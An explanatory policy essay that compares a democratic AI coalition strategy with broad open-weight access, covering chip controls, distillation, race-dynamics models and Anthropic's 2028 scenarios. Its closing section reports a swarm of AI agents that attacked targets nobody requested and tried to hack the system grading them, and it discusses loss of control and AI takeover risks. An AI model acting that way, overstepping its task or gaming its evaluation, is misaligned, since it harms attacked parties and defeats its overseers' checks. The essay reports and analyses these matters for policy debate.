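# Should democracies lead an AI coalition against authoritarian rivals, or open access to models and infrastructure?

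## What exactly is being chosen between?

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the world's most capable AI models. These frontier models write software, carry out research tasks, find security holes in programs and answer specialist questions. Governments expect them to matter for economic growth and military power, so they have to decide who else may have the models and in what form.

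Under the coalition strategy, democracies would pool their AI resources, deny them to authoritarian rivals, and use the resulting lead to set rules and attract members. The broad-access strategy would instead make models, documentation and computing power available to as many people as possible, across borders and political systems. The authoritarian rival is nearly always China, the only authoritarian country with well-funded laboratories close to the frontier.

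### The things a country can share or withhold

In practice, an AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. They store what the model learned in training and determine how it responds to any input. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows why it matters who holds the weights file. Willison (2026) recorded in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that on 23 October 2026 Moonshot offered the model only through its own servers, at $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent in and $10 per million returned. Under this arrangement, called hosted access, the developer keeps the file and can monitor customers, refuse requests or end the service. On 4 November Moonshot put the weights online. The model has since had "open weights", meaning that anyone with enough hardware can run it without going through Moonshot.

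Open-source AI is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires a developer to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share all of it for any purpose. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that many releases called "open" fall short because the developer has withheld the data or part of the code. Meta's Llama models are the usual example. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, told a summit panel in February 2026 that Llama 2 and Llama 3 are not really open source (transcript in Digital Watch, *Global Perspectives on Openness and Trust in AI*, 2026). A hospital can adapt an open-weight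 model to local needs but may have no way to find out which medical texts it was trained on.

Documentation is a separate choice from releasing the weights. A developer can publish an account of how it built and tested a model while keeping the weights secret, or publish the weights and explain very little. The second combination is common in China. Laboratories there often release their weights, but *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025.

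Compute means the chips and data centres that developers need to train models and run them for customers. Export controls are legal limits on supplying this hardware to foreign countries or nationals, and the best-known example is the American ban on selling the most advanced AI chips to China. The Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. They can do so because American law, as of May 2026, covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet.

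The last term, distillation, means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. A company might put a million questions to a strong model, save the answers and train a cheaper model on them. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic and others object when Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models. Distillation lets users who have only hosted access to a model copy some of what its developer is keeping back.

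At the end of 2026, the strongest models are American and mostly closed, meaning that their developers sell hosted access and keep the weights. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first as of 3 December. It puts the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind. The research institute Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average gap between open and closed models since January at four months. Both comparisons exclude unreleased models.

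### The two strategies in their supporters' terms

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the coalition strategy most fully in a 2026 policy essay. He believes AI is likely to become the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation, and could also make repression permanent. He therefore argues that democracies should form a coalition of sovereign states. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and work together to deny both to adversaries. They would align their rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks, defend one another, and reject AI-powered repression at home. They would also spread the benefits of AI, for instance by harmonising drug approvals so that AI-designed medicines reach patients sooner. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and then admit any country prepared to meet its standards, ideally the whole world.

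Some governments already use softer language of this kind. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs commits its signatories to "trusted partnership" and calls for AI to be built on trusted collaboration and economic security, from critical minerals and energy to chip manufacturing.

Anthropic has money at stake because it sells hosted access to closed models. Tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would both hold back competitors that offer cheap substitutes. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the companies with most to gain if Washington moved against open weights. Anthropic's paper recommends three policies: closing the gaps in chip controls, stopping distillation by Chinese laboratories, and promoting American AI abroad. None of them is a ban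 on open weights.

The fullest recent statement of the case for open access is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published on 24 July. It had 25 signatories on its first day and now has more than 200, including Nvidia, Meta and Amazon. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but have since joined; Anthropic has not signed. The signatories argue that open weights let a start-up or university build on an advanced model without paying frontier prices for every task, free customers from dependence on a single supplier, and allow many outsiders to look for faults. They concede that developers lose control of weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but respond that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. They ask policymakers to widen access to compute for start-ups and researchers, support shared datasets, tools and evaluation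 methods, and show restraint in regulating open models.

These companies have a stake too. Nvidia makes most of its money from AI chips, and wider adoption of open models would increase its chip sales, as Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune's report on the letter. Microsoft rents out data centres where customers can run such models. Meta has built much of its standing in AI on models that anyone can download.

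The letter's signatories address an American government and promise American leadership, so the broad access they propose is far from complete. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further when he shared the letter. In his post, reproduced by The State of AI, he predicted that AI would "be built by every country" and said open models enable sovereignty, though he also wanted closed frontier models to exist alongside them. Sovereignty is more central to the argument outside the United States. Amba Kak, of the AI Now Institute, told the February panel that "open" had become a stand-in for democratisation, participation, agency and even sovereignty. On the same panel, Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, suggested that middle powers, countries with money and skills but no frontier developer, could use open models to build digital independence together without creating every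 component themselves.

### Who, and how

The two strategies address different questions. The coalition strategy is about who should have advanced AI, with members getting it first and adversaries not at all, while the broad-access strategy is about developers releasing it in a form that people can download, inspect and change. Someone can take a position on one question and not the other, or combine the two strategies. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) combines them by urging Washington to spend tens of billions of dollars so that the leading open-weight models are American and safer than the Chinese ones.

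How a developer releases a model can determine who gets it. A chip is a single physical object, so its seller can choose the buyer. The provider of a hosted service can also choose its customers, though imperfectly. But model weights are a file that anyone can copy once it is published, so a developer that publishes a frontier model's weights makes them available to adversaries as well as to members of a coalition.

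The table compares the strategies layer by layer. Its coalition column follows Amodei and Anthropic, and its broad-access column follows the open letter, Huang and the Open Source Initiative's definition. "Inferred" marks a position that fits the strategy's aims but that these supporters do not state explicitly.

| Layer | Coalition strategy | Broad-access strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking equipment | Share freely among members; withhold from adversaries | Sell to buyers in every country (inferred) |
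| Data centres | Promote trusted American infrastructure abroad; shut Chinese laboratories out of foreign sites that hold restricted chips | Widen access for start-ups and researchers, in other countries as well as at home (inferred for other countries) |
| Weights | Keep those of the strongest models from adversaries, and so unpublished (inferred) | Publish for anyone to download; closed models may exist alongside |
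| Hosted access | Sell to members and partners; refuse Chinese laboratories and penalise distillation | Sell to all comers, with downloads as the alternative (inferred) |
| Training data and code | Protect as commercial and national assets (inferred) | Share datasets and tools; under the open-source definition, also the full training code and a complete description of the data |
| Documentation | Agree compatible standards; let regulators learn from one another how to measure risks | Publish for everyone |

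The two sides conflict more in some rows than in others. They have little to dispute on documentation, since a coalition loses nothing obvious by publishing its safety tests, and Anthropic itself faults Chinese laboratories for not publishing theirs. On chips, the letter's signatories ask for wider access to compute at home and request nothing about exports, so a government could grant everything in the letter and keep its chip controls. But a government cannot satisfy both sides on the weights of the most capable models.

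### A health service looks for an AI system

Suppose a national health service in a middle power wants an AI system to summarise patient records, draft letters to patients and help doctors check diagnoses.

If the country belongs to the coalition, its health service can buy hosted access to the world's best models, and the country can import chips for a national data centre. Its regulators can use what foreign regulators have learned about testing such systems, and patients may get new drugs sooner through shared approvals. But the service does not get the weights. Unless the developer agrees to a special arrangement, patient records must go to servers that someone else runs, and the service depends on a contract.

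Several parties could end that arrangement. The developer could raise its prices, retire the model or refuse certain medical uses. The coalition could suspend a member that breaks its standards. The developer's own government could also intervene, as the US government did in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic saw no other way to comply and switched both models off for every customer. According to Anthropic, the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit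 Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (notice reposted in Willison 2026).

A health service that had built on Fable 5 would have lost access to it for nearly three weeks because of a dispute that had nothing to do with medicine or with the service's own country. But Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout, so a service with a tested fallback could have kept running on a weaker system.

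Amodei's essay leaves open how the coalition would treat countries that are neither members nor adversaries. In one passage he wants to deny the supply chain to "those outside" the coalition, and in another only to adversaries. The difference determines whether a non-aligned country's health service can buy chips.

Under the broad-access strategy, the same service could download Kimi K3.1 Pro or Amazon Ergo, accept a model some months behind the best, and run it in its own data centre. Records would stay on machines it controls, and its engineers could train the model further on clinical notes in the national language. The system would also keep working if the connection to an outside cloud failed, which Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) lists among the advantages of running models locally. If the developer had met the full open-source standard,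 the service could also study what the model was trained on. In exchange, the service would have to buy and run the hardware, install updates, and make sure the safeguards still hold after its own changes, work that a hosted provider otherwise does.

Nobody could take back the downloaded file. Özcan and colleagues warn that open weights come with "no undo button" if they are misused, but this also means the hospital can't lose the model it has. It is only sure of keeping that version, though. If Moonshot or Amazon kept the next model closed, the service would fall further behind the frontier each month. Its access to hardware isn't guaranteed either. A service that rents capacity from a cloud company can lose the lease, and Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. A service that owns its data centre still has to replace worn-out chips, and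 the most advanced ones come from companies subject to American and allied export controls. So even a health service that relies entirely on open weights needs some government's permission for its hardware.

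## Why do some argue that democracies should form a coalition and keep a lead?

Companies in the United States and allied democracies supply the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. Supporters of a coalition want those countries to use their control over hardware to stay ahead of China and to reward other countries for joining them.

Several versions of the idea appeared in mid-2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that AI far more capable than people would decide the military balance, and that the United States and its allies had to build it before China did. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, proposed "Chips for Peace", under which member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and work together to stop outsiders from undercutting them. Later that summer Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief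 executive, called in the Washington Post for an American-led coalition to make a democratic vision of AI prevail over an authoritarian one. OpenAI sells closed models, so Altman had much the same commercial stake as Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei called his version an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the research institute RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. He hoped that even the remaining adversaries would eventually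 be better off giving up the competition. He also saw no strong reason to expect AI to advance democracy by itself, since better surveillance and propaganda help autocrats. On that view, wide access to AI would not be enough to spread freedom.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, focused on what governments and others could do with powerful AI. In May, Anthropic's *2028* set the strategy's target at a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described the coalition. His later essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), ask companies and governments to slow AI development but keep the core of the strategy. Amodei wants Washington to seek safety agreements with China while keeping export controls, and he rejects a pause partly because he believes authoritarian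 states must not build powerful AI first.

### The premises

The argument rests on five premises:

1. AI will become a dominant source of military and economic power.
2. AI will free repressive governments from their dependence on human enforcers.
3. The countries that lead in AI will shape the rules for its use.
4. Democracies can gain and keep a lead by controlling compute.
5. A lead will give them bargaining power over authoritarian states.

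Evidence can count for or against all five claims, although several concern AI systems that nobody has built yet. The conclusion also depends on value judgements. One is that elected governments ought to hold this power, which Anthropic states as a belief. Another is that preventing AI-enabled dictatorship is worth the cost and danger of competing for the lead. Someone could accept all five claims and still reject the strategy because they think no group of states should have such an advantage over the rest.

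Some supporters of a coalition argue that a lead in AI could bring a large military advantage. Amodei describes a data centre running millions of copies of a model that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He imagines a country with 100 million of these AI workers, which could assign ten million each to military strategy, drone manufacture and weapons research. A rival three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. The best present evidence comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic reports that the model helped the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A hostile government with the model could have looked for the same kind of bugs to break in.

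Being a few months ahead can matter a good deal in one field, but that is far from military domination. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into such domination, and why it should outweigh manufacturing, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances. Amodei argues that the advantage may not stay marginal. Each generation of AI can help to build the next, so he fears that the leader could pull away and become very hard to catch. He doubts that nuclear weapons would protect the country left behind, because powerful AI might find its submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches. He admits that none of this may prove feasible, but says the stakes are too high to count on that.

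The strong form of the premise therefore depends on AI speeding up its own development. Evidence for this has grown. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. It is less clear that the first country to reach this stage would stay ahead, since a rival a few months behind could start the same process. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the common belief that whoever first builds AI with general human-level abilities wins. Anthropic also rejects that belief and describes a contest with no finish line, but Amodei's fear of a runaway leader is close to it.

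To repress people, dictators have always needed police, informers and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. Amodei expects AI to remove that limit. Armed drones could follow dissidents, a surveillance system could read a whole country's messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, and a personal AI companion could spend years shaping its user's opinions. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring to repress people on a scale human officers could not manage alone.

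Xinjiang supports the premise but exposes a gap in the argument. The Chinese authorities built that system with technology far behind today's frontier. A government can control its own population without the world's best model, as long as its model works well enough against people who have nothing comparable. Amodei partly concedes this when he warns that several evenly matched powers could each repress their own people, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A lead for democracies could protect other countries from Chinese coercion, but it would help people inside China only if a chip shortage limited how much AI the state could run, or if the coalition bargained on their behalf.

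Anthropic argues that the political systems in which developers build the most advanced AI will shape the norms for using it. Developers could shape these norms by deciding what their models will refuse to do, since foreign customers inherit those decisions. A lead could also give governments time to agree on rules before their rivals have the same capabilities. The paper offers less evidence for this argument than for its claims about chips. Anthropic also worries that China could win foreign markets with second-tier models that are cheap and good enough. If so, the country whose models people use most may have more influence than the country with the best ones. That would weaken the case for keeping the strongest weights private, because publishing weights is one of the quickest ways to get a model used abroad.

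**Compute.** Export controls need to work only for a limited time. Amodei thinks China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI will fall within those years. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant factor governments can control. Chinese executives have complained of a chip shortage. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that his company's problem was bans on chip shipments, never money. Liang has a reason to stress the importance of chips, since he would like to buy them.

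A common objection is that scarcity will push Chinese laboratories to invent more efficient methods. Anthropic answers that finding such methods takes many experiments, and experiments take compute, so the side with more chips should find more of them. This is plausible as long as export controls hold, but smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation have all weakened them.

**Bargaining.** Anthropic says democracies need a lead to get favourable terms from authoritarian states, and expects it to give the United States leverage over China on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. For this to work, China would have to believe that it could not catch up and that the coalition would keep its promises. Bauschard asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is against American security interests.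 They worry partly that seeking a lead would itself create a dangerous race.

Some cooperation has come without a commanding lead. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this in November 2026, when the best Chinese models were only months behind. But a hotline requires little of either side, and agreeing to one doesn't show whether China would accept limits on its own AI.

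Bauschard also offers a more modest position. He agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, and he wants democracies to be strong enough technologically, economically and militarily to deter aggression. Someone who accepts the premises about power and repression could adopt this position and go no further, because deterrence requires strong AI but doesn't obviously require the other side to be two years behind.

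### What members would share, and how the group would grow

Amodei's June essay lists six operating goals. The table separates what each would give members from what it would ask of them.

| Goal | What members would gain | What members would do |
|---|---|---|
| Manage the supply chain | Free exchange of chips and chipmaking equipment | Deny both to adversaries; coordinate and tighten export controls |
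| Address AI's risks | Shared knowledge of how to measure and reduce risks; help in tracking terrorists and other misusers | Adopt compatible rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks |
| Share AI's benefits | Faster spread of economic gains; earlier access to AI-designed drugs | Coordinate trade and regulation, including medical approvals |
| Defend one another | Protection from adversaries' AI; shared intelligence | Help to produce enough cyberdefences, drones and classified computing capacity |
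| Reject AI-powered repression | Assurance that partners accept the same limits | Adopt safeguards against abuse by their own governments |
| Cooperate on the economy | Support against job crises that spread across borders | Coordinate income support and stabilisation policies |

The rules on risk would affect open access. At home, Amodei wants qualified outsiders to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Governments could block a model that failed, or reverse its release. He also wants developers of advanced models to protect their weights against theft. A country that adopted these rules might still allow open weights for models that passed the tests, but its regulators would have to be confident that a model was safe before its developer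 published the weights, since nobody can recall them once they are downloaded.

The founding democracies would use the chip supply chain to attract new members. Sharing chips among themselves and denying them to others would make membership more valuable and exclusion more damaging, which would give governments with weaker ties to the group a reason to accept its standards. Each new member would also bring customers for the coalition's technology and leave the rival with fewer partners. Anthropic expects the lead to attract allies, who would then strengthen the lead. The US government has already started to organise friendly countries around chip supplies through its Pax Silica initiative.

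The proposed terms of entry have changed since 2024. *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed giving countries benefits in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. The June essay welcomes countries that are "less naturally aligned" if they meet the coalition's standards. Under that wording, a monarchy that accepted limits on AI surveillance might be able to join without holding elections.

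Amodei doesn't explain how strict the standards should be. Strict standards would exclude states with money and energy that the coalition would like on its side. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends drawing such "swing states" closer through technology partnerships. But lenient standards could put powerful AI in the hands of governments that might abuse it. Amodei urges caution about placing very large data centres in countries with weak legal protections, because their rulers could seize them.

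Being left out of the coalition also hurts a country less when it has a good substitute, such as a Chinese open-weight model. The more capable the freely available models are, the less the coalition can ask of applicants.

### Two versions of 2028

Anthropic divides the competition with China into four fronts: which countries build the most capable models ("intelligence"), which use them most at home ("domestic adoption"), which supply the rest of the world ("global distribution"), and which stay politically stable as their economies change ("resilience"). It considers intelligence the most important because better models bring military advantages and attract customers, but it accepts that a country with slightly weaker models could win the competition by using them faster and selling them more cheaply.

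Its paper then describes two imagined outcomes. In the good one, Washington has closed the gaps in its chip controls and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American models reach in 2028. Democracies use that time to fix their software and write the rules. Chinese AI companies have few customers outside a small group of autocracies, and Beijing has reasons to negotiate.

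In the bad outcome, Washington has left the gaps open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are a few months behind, but Beijing has deployed them faster across its economy and armed forces. Its hackers have gained access to critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, with models that are cheap and good enough, which gives the Chinese government influence over those markets.

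The gap between American and Chinese models in the bad outcome is about the same as the real one in 2026. Anthropic put the American lead in May at several months or more, and Raschka's ranking in December had Moonshot's best model 93 days behind the closed frontier. The bad outcome could therefore happen without a Chinese breakthrough if things continue as they are. Anthropic argues that the same few months become more dangerous as the models become more powerful, which follows if its premise about military power is right. Its target of a 12 to 24 month lead is also ambitious. That is roughly four to eight times the 93-day gap, and Anthropic says only that it "may be possible" to secure such a lead.

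The scenarios illustrate a policy argument and leave out complicating outcomes that a government choosing a strategy would have to weigh. China might build enough chips of its own despite tighter controls. The United States might gain its lead and then use it badly, or China might respond to a growing American lead with sabotage.

### Anthropic would profit from the policy

Anthropic's financial stake has grown while it has been making this argument. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* pointed out that the company filed a draft for a stock-market listing in June 2026, the month the coalition essay appeared. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was leading the commercial race while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Its shares now trade publicly, and according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh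 (2026), they rose about 8% in early trading on the news of Amodei's November proposals. Anthropic also sells to the armed forces. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* mentions a $200 million Pentagon contract. It also cites critics who accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition.

None of this makes the premises false, since whether chips are the main constraint on Chinese laboratories doesn't depend on who benefits from the answer. People who don't sell AI models have reached similar conclusions, including O'Keefe and CNAS, which wants stronger enforcement of export controls. Anthropic has also accepted some cost. Chhabra testified that since September 2025 it has refused to serve companies anywhere whose majority owners are based in China or other restricted regions. That is some evidence of sincerity, though the rule also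 makes it harder for competitors to distill Anthropic's models.

Anthropic's conflict of interest matters most for claims outsiders can't check, such as how quickly its unreleased models are improving. It also matters for the remedies Anthropic proposes. Its good outcome includes two different aims, keeping a frontier model away from the Chinese military and keeping a cheap Chinese model out of a hospital in Brazil. Anthropic gives a security reason for the second aim, arguing that foreign customers would give China's AI industry footholds and its government influence. But Anthropic's commercial interest is also most obvious there, so the claim needs independent support.

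### Democracies can misuse AI too

Current Affairs magazine objects that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, then offers a dangerous technology to the American military under a president who has already invaded another country. On this view, a US-led coalition would not protect anyone from the abuse of AI.

Amodei accepts more of this criticism than his critics suggest. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors who might use AI to seize power, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies. He worries about them for the same reason he fears dictatorships. Democratic safeguards depend partly on officials and soldiers refusing unlawful orders, and AI would let a government act with far fewer people.

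In response, he would require members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards similar to those Amodei proposes for the United States. Autonomous weapons would need oversight from courts, legislatures and senior human supervisors, and the government could not use fully autonomous ones at home. Security agencies could no longer get around privacy law by buying personal data in bulk from private companies. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's own.

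Amodei names no body to enforce the condition. His essay includes no inspections or procedure for suspending a member, and he promises that every nation would keep full authority over its own affairs. The United States itself would have trouble meeting the condition. When he wrote in June 2026, American law still allowed the bulk purchases he wants to stop, and the ban on domestic autonomous weapons was only a proposal.

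Other members could in theory withhold hardware from a government that broke the rules. The Dutch company ASML makes essential chipmaking machines, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips. But their governments rely on the United States for frontier models and military support, so they would find it very hard to withhold hardware from it. The United States can cut them off much more easily, as its June 2026 order against Anthropic showed.

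The condition could therefore keep a repressive applicant out, but it would do little to restrain the coalition's most powerful member. Only American courts, legislators and voters could do that, and Amodei says such safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. This doesn't make a Chinese lead any safer, since the Communist Party faces no independent courts or competitive elections. But anyone persuaded by Amodei's account of repression has reason to want his domestic safeguards in law before the United States gains the lead he recommends.

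## Does a lead buy time for safety, or does seeking one create the race?

A developer that spends an extra three months testing a model gives its competitors three months to catch up. Supporters of the coalition strategy conclude that democracies need a lead long enough to use part of it for safety work. Critics expect China to see the pursuit of such a lead as a threat and speed up, which would leave both sides with less time for that work.

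### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

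Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where s is the leader's chance of success and 1 − e is the value to the second team of a rival's success. The second team therefore does better by overtaking when s − D > s(1 − e), or s > D/e. The leader can choose a safety level up to D/e, with a maximum of 1, without giving the second team a reason to cut safety and overtake. Armstrong and colleagues give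 the same formula.

| Leader's advantage (D) | Enmity (e) | Safety the leader can afford (D/e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

If the leader in the bottom row chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which would be worth about 0.4 to it. Losing would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the second team would race.

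Both camps can use this result. Raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.5 makes the race safer, as the coalition's supporters say, and so does halving the enmity. But one policy can change both numbers. For example, a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4 allow a safety level of 0.5. If chip controls widen the lead to 0.5, but the rival takes them as a hostile act and enmity rises to 1, safety is still 0.5. If the controls widen the lead only to 0.3 and enmity rises by the same amount, safety falls to 0.3.

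A government can't use the model to work out which of these cases it is in. In the model, a lead is the amount of safety the second team must give up to catch up, and nobody knows how to convert Moonshot's 93 days into that unit. The model also treats enmity as fixed and ends the game when one team wins. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams should merge, because more competitors usually mean more danger. Amodei's coalition would only partly follow that advice, since it would unite governments while their AI companies kept competing.

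### Knowing a rival's strength is different from having its model

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own, a 33% chance if each knows only its own, and a 42% chance if each knows both. A team that knows a rival is right behind it has a reason to cut precautions, while a team that can't tell where it stands has to choose one level of caution for every possible situation. But when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

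This kind of openness concerns facts about capability, such as test scores. Closed developers already share scores with nearly every release while keeping their weights private. Publishing weights gives the rival some of the capability itself. If a leader ahead by 0.5 released a model that raised its fully hostile rival's capability by 0.3, the lead would shrink to 0.2, and the level of safety it could maintain would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technology among the ways to build trust, and greater trust could make up for the loss. In this example, though, enmity would have to fall from 1 to 0.4 to restore the original level of safety.

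In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom expected open science and open code to make the race closer, leaving the leader less able to slow down near the end. He was more in favour of sharing safety techniques and letting outsiders examine a project's goals. Open documentation of how a developer tested a model for deception helps others to be careful, but a complete account of how the developer trained it also helps a rival to catch up.

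### A lead may not restrain the country behind

In the 2013 model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, but with real technologies the country in second place can also cause one by deploying something unsafe to narrow the gap. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) analysed when states use a risky technology before they have learned to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile, the laggard may use it while still behind, and the leader's own caution then gives much less protection.

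China at the end of 2026 is behind but very capable, so the level of hostility matters a great deal. The worst result would be a lead that leaves China both strong and frightened. Chip controls could help by making Chinese laboratories less capable, or do harm by making Beijing more willing to gamble.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he argues that developers are closer to building AI that surpasses people in general ability than to knowing how to control it. He says that, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides would lose as soon as either built it. He wants the United States and China each to impose safety standards on their own companies out of self-interest, and to compete on AI tools that people can control.

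In terms of the 2013 model, Tegmark's argument puts a ceiling on the safety level, s. If nobody knows how to build the strongest systems with s above 0.3, the chance of disaster is at least 70%, however far ahead the leader is. A lead helps only if researchers can use the extra time to raise the ceiling. Bauschard sees a related gap in Amodei's argument and asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances.

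Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume, as coalition supporters might, that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally and put survival first. A country about to fall permanently behind would then have a strong reason to attack or sabotage its rival beforehand. They also expect a race to raise the danger of losing control of the AI and to undermine liberal democracy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the point about war to Taiwan, arguing that a race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into fighting. On this argument, a bigger lead can be more dangerous than a small one, the opposite of what D/e implies.

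Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does too, and races only because it fears the other will. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue, using a mathematical model, that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence.

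Cooperation is easier in a trust dilemma, but leaders in both capitals have to believe they are in one. A government confident that its own engineers can control superintelligence would still prefer to win. Each side also needs some way to check that the other has stopped. The argument about pre-emptive attack is strongest when a decisive advantage is close, and much weaker against a lead of a few months in models that a rival can soon match.

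### The coalition's advocates now want to slow down

In two essays on pacing, Amodei seeks to keep the lead while making the race less dangerous. In September 2026 he gave a second reason for slowing down, besides AI's growing role in building its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the model-sharing company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the system grading their work. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

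His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Frontier companies give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

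Amodei's AI slowdown plan brings in China at the last step, as a possible partner. But the essay that set out the plan also repeated Anthropic's call for tighter chip controls, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

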